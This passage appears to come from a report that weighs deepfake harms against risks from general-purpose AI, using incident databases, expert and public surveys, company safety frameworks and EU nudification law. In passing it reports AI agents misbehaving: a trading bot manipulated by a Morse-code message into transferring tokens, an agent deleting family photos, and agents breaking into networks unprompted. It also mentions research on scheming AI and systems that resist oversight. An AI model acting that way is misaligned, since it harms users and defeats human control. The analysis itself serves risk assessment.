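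Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, included accidents as well. They took all the generative AI cases from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, 499 in total, and left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement. For each case they recorded:

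- what the system produced (text, pictures, video or sound);
- up to two groups of people harmed;
- up to two of 41 kinds of harm, arranged in 12 categories;
- every failure that contributed, from a list of 14.

Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 cases (40%). Problematic collection or use of data contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and false statements by a model to 56. Malicious use was also the leading failure in four categories of harm: loss of autonomy, political and economic harm, psychological harm, and harm to finances or business. Li and colleagues found that deepfakes accounted for most of the malicious cases in those categories. They don't give an overall share for deepfakes, and the 40% doesn't measure it because "malicious use" also includes security threats.

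Of the same 499 cases, text systems accounted for 219, and systems producing pictures (93), video (76) or sound (49) accounted for 218. The remaining 62 involved several kinds of output. Deepfakes were the main form of deliberate abuse, but language models produced about as many incidents overall, many of them mistakes such as invented legal citations.

One weakness of the severity coding is that the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome if a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the advice had been wrong.

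Later counts show the same pattern that Marchal and colleagues found. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026) collected 1,126 cases, in which the most common risks were disinformation and false output, impersonation and fraud, and damage to reputation or dignity. Scams and impersonation were the largest theme in both of Atherton's batches. These results aren't independent, though, because the studies draw on many of the same news stories and, in some cases, the same databases.

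### Five incidents ranked in two ways

Five entries from Atherton's May to July list show how much the ranking depends on what one counts.

| Reported incident | Risk | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| A message in Morse code got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer tokens | Agent | $200,000 |
| A fake video of the YouTube star MrBeast promoted a cryptocurrency scam to a woman in Ontario | Deepfake | $14,000 |
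| An extortionist imitated the voice of a Washington man's daughter | Deepfake | $13,000 |
| A caller imitated a relative of somebody in Indore, India | Deepfake | About $2,000 |
| School students in Tasmania made pornographic images of female classmates | Deepfake | No figure |

Deepfakes lead four to one by count. If severity is measured in money, the agent case ranks first, because it cost nearly seven times as much as the three deepfake scams combined. But that measure leaves out what happened to the Tasmanian girls, and someone who considers that worse than the loss of some tokens would rank deepfakes first on severity too.

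The result also depends on which five incidents are in the table. The same list has another case from Ontario, in which a fake video of Canada's prime minister helped scammers take nearly $1 million from an older person. If that case replaced the MrBeast scam, deepfakes would lead by money too.

Giving every incident a severity score wouldn't settle the matter, because people disagree about the scores. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings from several language models matched the experts' final ratings at least that closely, but 0.31 is low. Rare incidents can also be severe. The news site Cybernews found only 37 cases of violent or unsafe content in the database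 for 2025 but considered them the most severe category, according to TechRound. Some involved chatbots and self-harm, which fall under neither deepfakes nor hacking.

### How reporting distorts the counts

An event has to pass six steps to enter a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and report it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and judge that it fits the definition of an incident. Because an event must pass every step, small differences between kinds of harm at each one can multiply into a large difference in how many are recorded.

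Suppose deepfake and agent incidents were equally common, but a deepfake had a 65% chance of clearing each of the six hurdles and an agent incident had a 50% chance. The database would then include about 7.5% of the deepfakes (0.65⁶) and 1.6% of the agent incidents (0.5⁶). That is almost five to one, the same ratio as in Atherton's two batches. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that differences in reporting alone could produce the deepfakes' lead.

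**Press interest.** Li and colleagues suspect that databases overstate deepfake impersonations because these are sensational and easy to understand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public attention to AI increases reporting, but that individual incidents may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. Agent incidents may therefore now be more likely to be reported than deepfakes. The February to April batch includes an agent that deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, which would probably not have made the news if a person had done it. Another fake celebrity advertisement may get no coverage.

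*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, and every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than directly from a child. Between February and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 23 entries about synthetic sexual images from around the world. In the first half of that year, British children alone made 420 reports of suspected fakes of themselves. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one entry can cover a whole school, but the database clearly misses most of this abuse.

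Company secrecy probably hides more break-ins than deepfakes. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the American securities regulator. The companies had disclosed only 33 (1.7%) in those filings. The EU requires companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse records that developers keep to themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered cases of AI misbehaviour from posts on X, adds that confidentiality may prevent professional programmers from sharing what they see.

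The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later ones may start a new entry, so a scandal that leads to a lawsuit and then a trial can appear several times. The monitor also has entries for general stories, such as OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) and OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026). Each describes a trend made up of cases that may have their own entries. Counts of cyber risk can be inflated in this way too, since a general warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security also has an entry.

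Counting entries can also understate harm, and this error can be much larger. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-cloning software and allegedly cheated more than 20,000 victims of at least $28 million. The case is a single entry in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases came from a few entries that summarised many conversations, so a count of 12 would have been almost meaningless as a measure of scale.

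A database can't record a catastrophe before it happens, and a few years without one are only weak evidence of safety. The OECD's hazard category, which includes warnings, doesn't solve this problem, because the count depends on how often people issue warnings and journalists repeat them.

Of the five senses of "larger", the counts are mainly relevant to how much harm is happening now. They support the claim that deepfakes cause more publicly reported incidents than agents and cyberattacks do, which is weaker than the claim that deepfakes harm more people. The counts don't measure severity, so we can't calculate expected harm from them. They also don't measure how much harm AI adds, which would require a matching list of frauds, fake images and break-ins that didn't involve AI.

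## Surveys that ask which risk is worse

In a survey, researchers can ask the same people about both deepfakes and general-purpose AI, including harm that hasn't happened yet, which incident databases don't record. The answers are still opinions, and how people rank the two risks depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

The most detailed recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 specialists from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and may change their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

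The participants gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add comments. In October and again in November, they saw how everyone had answered in the previous round, read the anonymised reasons and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The researchers used a list of 24 AI risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk they knew about professionally, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse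 of democracy worldwide.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
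| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The top two categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, such as by writing malware or designing a biological weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as hacking and deception that could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or an AI system with the wrong goals. A cyberattack that AI agents launched without being told to would fit better under "dangerous capabilities".

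The gap between 21.5% and 21.0% is well within the margins of error, which run from about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and from 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks. The lead over false information is larger, although the margins still overlap slightly.

Safeguards cut the estimates for the first four risks by about two fifths to three fifths. The biggest falls in percentage points came where the estimates started high, so they don't show that hacking or weapons are especially easy to control. Saeri and colleagues also described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

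Separately, the researchers asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6% with the loss of a shared reality, where personalised falsehoods leave people unable to agree on basic facts. If the experts had chosen three risks at random, an average of 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

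General-purpose AI's lead is fairly narrow, and the way the list divides the risks could explain it. An expert worried about hacking could choose weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, or both. Between 26.8% and 48.4% picked at least one of these, depending on how many picked both. For disinformation and the loss of a shared reality, the range is 22.1% to 43.7%. These ranges overlap so much that either pair could have attracted more people.

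Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first in the study, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that fraud and scams came first, with 27%. The discrepancy matters here because the fraud category includes some deepfakes.

### Deepfakes spread over several categories

The study has no category for deepfakes, so it gives no rating for them. Its definition of fraud and scams includes impersonating someone for money and "creating humiliating or sexual imagery", along with plagiarism in schools. Child sexual abuse material comes under toxic content, which also includes hate speech and profanity. A fake video intended to swing an election would come under disinformation.

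| Example | Category in the study | Specialists on the panel | Chance of catastrophic harm with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice asks for money, or a man makes a fake nude of a colleague | Fraud and scams | 93 | Between 5% and 10% |
| An offender makes child abuse images | Toxic content | 58 | Between 5% and 10% |
| A fake video shows a candidate withdrawing | Disinformation and influence | 96 | Between 5% and 10% |
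| A criminal uses AI to break into a hospital | Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 12% |
| Agents break into a company without being told to | Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 12% |

The published results put limits on the ratings for fraud and toxic content. Neither was among the five most severe risks, so each had an average severity of no more than 3.44. Neither was among the five risks that stayed above 10% with safeguards, and no risk fell below 5%, so both were between 5% and 10%. By these measures the experts rated both categories below weapons and cyberattacks. They would not necessarily have rated sexual deepfakes alone below cyberattacks, because the category that includes them also covers harms such as stolen pensions and plagiarised essays, which participants may have had in mind.

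The experts' comments suggest that they gave little attention to sexual images when considering fraud. None of the five excerpts the researchers chose to represent that category mentions such images. Under toxic content, however, one expert mentioned realistic pornographic material made from pictures of real people. So at least one participant seems to have considered sexual deepfakes under toxic content, although the definitions assign them to fraud.

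Another expert said fraud could lead to physical harm if scammers used AI to manipulate someone with access to a power grid or a hospital's systems and seriously disrupted them. The expert gave severe harm from this a 5% chance. The study could count such a case as either fraud or a cyberattack, because a deepfake would help the scammers gain access but the harm would come from the infrastructure failing.

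Different people also rated different categories. A fraud specialist who knew little about cybersecurity rated fraud and skipped cyberattacks. If the fraud specialists were more reluctant to give high ratings than the cybersecurity specialists, fraud would be rated lower than cyberattacks even if the two risks were equally severe. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone could choose from the whole list, but it doesn't measure severity.

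### What counts as level 5

The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, toxic content and loss of privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, which led the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm. This table applies the scale to examples, a few of which are real.

| Example | Level |
|---|---|
| Classmates share a fake nude of one girl | 1 or 2 |
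| Abusers target thousands of people with harassment | 3 |
| A company loses $25 million after a fake video call, as Arup did | 3 |
| One victim of sexual extortion dies by suicide | 3 |
| Americans report $893 million in AI-related losses in a year, as they did to the FBI for 2025 | 4 |
| A weapon kills 100,000 people | 4 |
| A cyberattack costs more than $100 billion | 5 |
| An attack cuts off power in several countries | 5 |

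The levels are very wide. Level 4 covers from a hundred deaths to a million. The harassment of thousands of people is at the same level as a single death. Some people would find that level much too high for the death, and others would find it much too low.

Mass image abuse is hard to place on this scale. Under toxic content, level 3 covers the targeted harassment of thousands of people, and level 4 requires something like nationwide disinformation or unrest. Under human rights, level 4 covers systematic violations that affect hundreds of thousands to millions of people. An expert could therefore rate the large number of sexualised images from Grok as a 3 or a 4, depending on whether they see it as offensive content or as a violation of rights. Few experts would probably regard image abuse as a global human rights catastrophe, which level 5 would require, but a large enough financial loss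 reaches level 5 automatically.

The scale's financial thresholds don't cover losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The first draft classed losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but some AI risks seemed to have passed that figure already, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, and one participant asked which level to choose for a loss in between.

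It also isn't clear whether a catastrophe has to be a single event. One expert wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", and another used the same figure for cyberattacks. The scale has no such threshold, so they had presumably divided $100 billion by the five years in the question and were adding up many ordinary crimes.

This changes what the percentages mean. At the 2025 rate of $20.9 billion a year, internet crime losses reported to the FBI would total about $104 billion over five years, enough to reach level 5 without any disaster. Losses in complaints that mention AI would total about $4.5 billion, or level 4. So an expert's answer on fraud could depend less on any forecast than on how much of today's fraud they attribute to AI, which nobody has measured well. The expert who thought AI-assisted cyberattacks were already doing more than $20 billion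 of damage a year may be right about the world as a whole, but gave no source.

Another participant pointed out that steady economic change could also qualify. If a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in pay. That loss would reach the threshold for level 5 even if society as a whole had become richer.

### Average severity and the worst case

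To rank the risks, the researchers turned each expert's points into an average level. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has a 20% chance of level 1, 30% each of levels 2 and 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5. Multiplying each level by its chance and adding the results gives an average of 2.55. The same page also gives the combined chance of the top three levels, here 50%, to show how likely serious harm is.

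Neither number is very informative about rare disasters. Suppose an expert is certain that image abuse will do level 3 harm, but gives cyberattacks a 30% chance of doing level 1 harm, 20% each for levels 2 and 3, and 15% each for levels 4 and 5.

| Measure | Image abuse | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 3.00 | 2.65 |
| Chance of level 3 or higher | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of level 5 | 0% | 15% |

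Image abuse ranks first on two measures and last on the third, although the expert's beliefs don't change. Averaging the levels gives the step from 4 to 5 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2, even though the higher step can mean tens of billions of dollars and the lower one only thousands. The average level is therefore a poor substitute for expected harm.

The real results show a milder version of the same effect. False information and dangerous capabilities had nearly the same average score, 3.44 and 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe was 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. For someone who cares most about the worst case, those percentages are more relevant than the averages.

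### How far to trust the percentages

The participants were specialists in AI risk, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 completed the survey, and they may have been more worried than those who didn't. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this. These problems are a good reason to doubt the size of the estimates but a weaker reason to doubt how the risks rank, because specialists in fraud probably worry too much about fraud for the same reasons that specialists in hacking worry too much about hacking.

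The lowest estimates are suspiciously high. Even with safeguards, every risk on the list had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5%, including AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. If the 24 risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures, because the same disaster could count under several headings, and they didn't ask about the combined chance. But such a high result suggests that people dividing 100 points among several levels find it hard to give any level almost none.

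A few alarmed participants can also raise an average substantially. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the average is 5.9%, which matches none of their estimates. The panel disagreed about severity most sharply at the catastrophic end, where the comparison between deepfakes and general-purpose AI matters most.

Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, at least sixty times lower than their own figure for dangerous capabilities. But those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. The Delphi study's financial threshold is far easier to reach, since a single hurricane has done more than $100 billion of damage, so both sets of estimates could be reasonable.

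The researchers also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, since an estimate of 21% would pass that test against a forecast of about 2%. One of the platform questions they cite is also about yet another event, one that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

Vasco Grilo raised a more basic problem in a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post that announced the study. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered every cause of each harm, not only AI. If they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the dangers, and might only be associated with them because people now use it for almost everything.

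Both sides of the comparison include harm that would happen without AI, since criminals would still commit fraud and states would still attack each other's networks. If the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack were 15% without AI and 21% with it, AI would add six percentage points, and an expert could honestly report either 21% or 6%. One participant asked whether "harm" meant the total or the difference that AI makes. The study therefore can't rank the two dangers by how much risk AI adds.

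*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, nevertheless argues that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable", citing guidelines for American dams. But engineers assessing a dam can draw on records of earlier failures, whereas the 10% here is an average of opinions. The paper is more careful in a footnote, where it describes 10% as a convenient reference level and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

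The latest answers date from November 2025, before most of the events that would now shape an expert's view. Grok began producing sexualised images in large numbers a month later. The break-in at Hugging Face, the perfect scores on Britain's hardest simulated network and the weaknesses in cryptography all followed in 2026. More of this news concerns general-purpose AI than deepfakes, so a new round might well widen the gap. But vivid recent events can make people overestimate a danger, so a higher number wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

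### A survey in which deepfakes came first

Another group of experts ranked the two dangers in the opposite order. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents rated how much concern a series of possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. They were most concerned about AI making it easy to spread false information, with deepfakes given as the example. This deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

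The disagreement with the Delphi study is smaller than it looks. A problem can deserve substantial concern because it is very likely, even if it would never kill a million people, and deepfakes were clearly spreading by late 2023. The respondents also included many people who build AI systems but don't specialise in their risks. In the same survey, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. So the field could put deepfakes at the top of a list of concerns and still take far worse outcomes seriously.

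The survey's age also matters, because its respondents had seen Stable Diffusion and early versions of ChatGPT but no agents that could break into a well-defended network. Its thirty-year period also extends far beyond the near term, though a longer period should, if anything, have led respondents to rate the more speculative danger higher.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* shows how much the time horizon can change a ranking. For its survey, more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the severity of all kinds of global risks.

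| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

Taken alone, the two-year ranking suggests that false information is a huge problem and AI hardly a problem at all. Over ten years, they rank almost level. The survey doesn't show whether AI's climb from 30th to 5th happens early or late, so its rank at five years is unclear.

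These categories fit the comparison even less well than those of the Delphi study. Misinformation includes lies that people write themselves, and cyber insecurity includes attacks that don't use AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI" could cover both deepfakes and agents. The high rank for misinformation therefore doesn't show that respondents consider deepfakes the larger risk.

### What the public thinks

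Surveys have seldom asked the public to choose between the two dangers, but some have included both. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in 2018 about 13 problems that AI might cause. Four stood out as both likely and important: AI that spreads fake and harmful content online, AI-enhanced cyberattacks, and two problems concerning privacy and surveillance. Americans evidently worried about fakes and hacking well before most of them had used a chatbot.

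For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Cybersecurity was the most common worry, shared by 84%. But the researchers did the fieldwork in late 2022, and "cybersecurity" probably made many people think of stolen passwords and bank details rather than an AI agent that plans its own attack.

In one of the few direct comparisons between the public and experts, the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. The two groups were about equally worried that people would get inaccurate information from AI, with 66% of the public and 70% of the experts highly concerned. They differed far more about job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and only 25% of the experts. The gap between the two groups therefore depends on the risk, but these figures don't compare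 deepfakes with hacking or biological weapons.

There is no good evidence that the public and experts rank the two risks in opposite orders. Both tend to put false content and cyberattacks near the top of their lists, and groups of experts differ from each other at least as much as experts differ from the public. The Delphi panel ranked general-purpose AI first when asked about catastrophe, while the AI Impacts respondents ranked deepfakes first when asked about concern.

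Questions about people's own lives could produce yet another ranking. Many American teenagers worry about appearing in AI-made sexual content. A 15-year-old girl can easily imagine a classmate making a fake sexual image of her, while an attack on her bank's cryptography is remote and hard to picture. She would probably tell a pollster that she was more likely to be the victim of a fake image, but she might also say, without contradicting herself, that the attack could do more damage to the country.

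## How governments, companies and researchers set priorities

A government should spend its next million euros where the money would prevent the most harm, which isn't always on the larger risk. Suppose image abuse does 100 units of harm a year and AI-assisted hacking does 200. If another €1 million for removing images and helping victims would prevent five units of harm, and the same sum for network security would prevent two, the money should go to image abuse, even though it is the smaller risk.

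Priorities also depend on who is already working on each problem. The first million spent on a neglected problem usually pays for the easiest improvements, and later millions achieve less. If a second million for image abuse would prevent less harm than the same money spent on network security, it should go to network security, so a sensible budget will often fund both. But heavy spending doesn't prove that a problem is under control, because the money may pay for measures that don't work. Budgets can also be hard to compare because some cover more than one problem. A police cybercrime unit, for example, may investigate both sexual extortion and ransomware.

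A government should also consider whether anyone can undo the harm. A company with a backup can restore a deleted database, so officials can wait for better evidence before they make rules about such accidents. Nobody can retrieve a fake nude that strangers have saved, recall an open-weight model or reverse a pandemic. Irreversible harm is a reason to act early on weak evidence, and both deepfakes and general-purpose AI can cause it.

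### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

In their November 2026 World Internet Conference report, Qiao and colleagues use some of these considerations to rate situations by urgency and potential consequences. They treat a situation as more urgent if harm is already frequent, spreads fast and leaves little time to intervene. They judge its potential consequences by how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. Combining the two scales gives four kinds of response.

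| Urgency | Potential consequences | Response | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local in each incident | Rapid response | Reporting, cooperation between platforms, warnings and remedies for victims |
| Low | Widespread, but slow to build up | Long-term monitoring | Tracking effects on different groups, adjusting training and teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Tests for dangerous abilities, limits on use, delayed release, ways to shut the system down |
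| Low | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review, user feedback |

By these criteria, nudification seems to need a rapid response. It happens constantly, a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon, and each incident usually harms one person or a few. An agent that can break into well-defended networks seems to need safeguards before deployment, because an attack on a power grid could harm a great many people before anyone stopped it.

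Both classifications are disputable. One fake nude may be a local incident, but xAI's decision to let Grok edit other people's photos led to sexualised images on a huge scale. Someone who classifies the release of the tool, rather than each picture, would want safeguards before deployment for image-editing tools too. The difficulty of retrieving the pictures is another reason to have safeguards in place first.

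Hacking could move in the other direction. Britain's NCSC found that criminals were using AI to exploit known weaknesses, and many such attacks affect one organisation at a time, so rapid response suits them. Once an open-weight model with the same abilities is available, it is too late for pre-release testing, and defenders can only prepare and respond. Qiao and colleagues say that one kind of risk can appear in several parts of the scheme, and that its position can change as abilities spread or safeguards improve.

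The scheme is more useful for choosing a type of response than for dividing a budget. It classes both nudification and dangerous hacking agents as urgent, and includes no measure of how much rapid response is worth giving up for better testing. In their broader assessment, Qiao and colleagues consider crime and misuse (including both fraud and cyberattacks), false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing current concerns. They want forward-looking assessment of catastrophic risks because the consequences could be severe and the triggers are still poorly understood.

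### Two international reports

The second *International AI Safety Report* narrows its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain this choice by what they call the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may adopt measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. They concentrate on the risks that scientists understand least, because the dilemma is worst there.

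Under this rule, an extremely common harm could get little space because scientists already understood it. Even so, AI-made content and crime is the first of the report's eight risk topics. It gets about five pages, compared with seven each for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and eight for loss of control. Page counts are a crude measure of priority, and a separate seven-page section on influence and manipulation is also relevant to political deepfakes.

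The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists priorities for technical research and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It puts cyberattacks and nudification together in the first of its three critical priorities, which is to prevent misuse and make society more resilient to it. The second is the safety of open-weight models, and the third is the control of AI systems that resist oversight.

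The two risks need different work, however. For image abuse, the main task is getting companies to adopt known safeguards, though Bengio and colleagues also want better measurement of how often it happens and how it affects children. For hacking, much of what they want doesn't exist yet. They call for a better understanding of how attackers might use AI, harder tests, tools that favour defenders, faster repair of software flaws and ways to detect campaigns run by groups of agents.

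A research funder could therefore reasonably spend more on studying hacking and agents, while a regulator might achieve more by making companies adopt existing protections against fake nudes. The consensus doesn't cover policy research, but it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

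The two documents aren't independent. Bengio chaired the first and sat on the steering committee of the second, and several other people worked on both. One of them, Stephen Casper, had argued in 2022 that the spread of image generators set a precedent for more dangerous systems.

### What triggers a company's safeguards

AI companies set priorities when they decide which abilities would make them delay or restrict a model. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Many name a dangerous ability, set a threshold for it and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses it.

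OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and began to address models that resist human control. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and kept hacking under review without a formal threshold. None of the three had a threshold for synthetic media.

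OpenAI's criteria help explain the omission. To get a threshold, a danger had to be capable of killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or of causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to be something people couldn't already do with older tools. Fake nudes fail the first test almost regardless of their number, because the harm to most victims counts as neither grave injury nor a large financial loss. They are also unlikely to pass the second, because people could already make them with Photoshop.

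All three companies deal with deepfakes mainly through usage rules, which forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, child abuse material and deceptive impersonation. In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion from its thresholds to its usage rules and misuse investigations. A company can enforce a usage rule by refusing a request or closing an account, but a breach doesn't normally delay the next model.

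This division makes sense if the aim is to prevent the worst case or limit the danger each new model adds, but less so to someone who thinks the number of people being harmed now should count. A model that made it slightly easier to build a biological weapon could be delayed, while an image editor that thousands of schoolchildren would misuse might be released with only a filter.

### Laws against fake nudes

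Legislators have given present victims more weight. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

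The version of the ban that negotiators agreed in May covered both apps that advertise nudification and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The ban could therefore apply to a general image editor even if its maker never intended it for this purpose. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through parliament, defended the ban in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement by saying that the apps affect real people, overwhelmingly women. He could make this argument without estimating the risk of any future disaster because the apps already have victims.

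Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers has barely begun. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the first day of the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) puts the number at nine of the top ten. The only site that seemed to be gone was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, and only about a sixth of those, just over six million, came from the EU, so most of their traffic would continue even if the EU blocked them all.

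The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they assess the risk that their services contribute to violence against women and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, according to Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026). Some national governments aren't ready. Austria, for example, hadn't named an authority to enforce the ban, as its Green party, Grüne (2026), complained in a press release. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has herself been the target of deepfakes, compared a ban without enforcement to a speed limit without cameras. A day or two is too soon to judge the law, but governments had known its start date since at least July.

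Some politicians have personal experience of deepfakes. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, October 2026) reports a search for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. The search connected 50 members with sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For many of the rest, the search found pages that offered AI tools beside a member's biography, or leftover search results for material that may have been removed or never existed. The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure to the market for sexual deepfakes more than the presence of fake images.

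Shultz and colleagues criticize EU rules that apply only after the harm is done, rely on victims to find and report the material, and put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often based abroad. They add that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas American and British rules now require it within 48 hours.

The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not regulate the software that makes the images. The EU's ban covers the software but not publication, so each law would fill a gap in the other. The evidence so far on the effects of American regulation is discouraging, at least for committed offenders, since activity continued on the three deepfake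 forums in the study that Fontana and colleagues cite.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The EU's powers over general-purpose models leave more to officials' judgement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. A duty to label deepfakes began the same day. The Next Web reported that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

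For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with €700 million for breaking the nudification ban. The act sets the same 7% maximum for every practice it prohibits, so the larger fine doesn't show that the EU considers fake nudes the larger risk. A ban suits software whose only purpose is abusive much better than it suits a model that can find software flaws, because defenders need such models too.

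Enforcement here has also only just started. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the break-ins by their agents. In October The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the act's research exemption might cover such tests. If they are right, the EU's rules wouldn't apply to some of the most serious known incidents involving agents.

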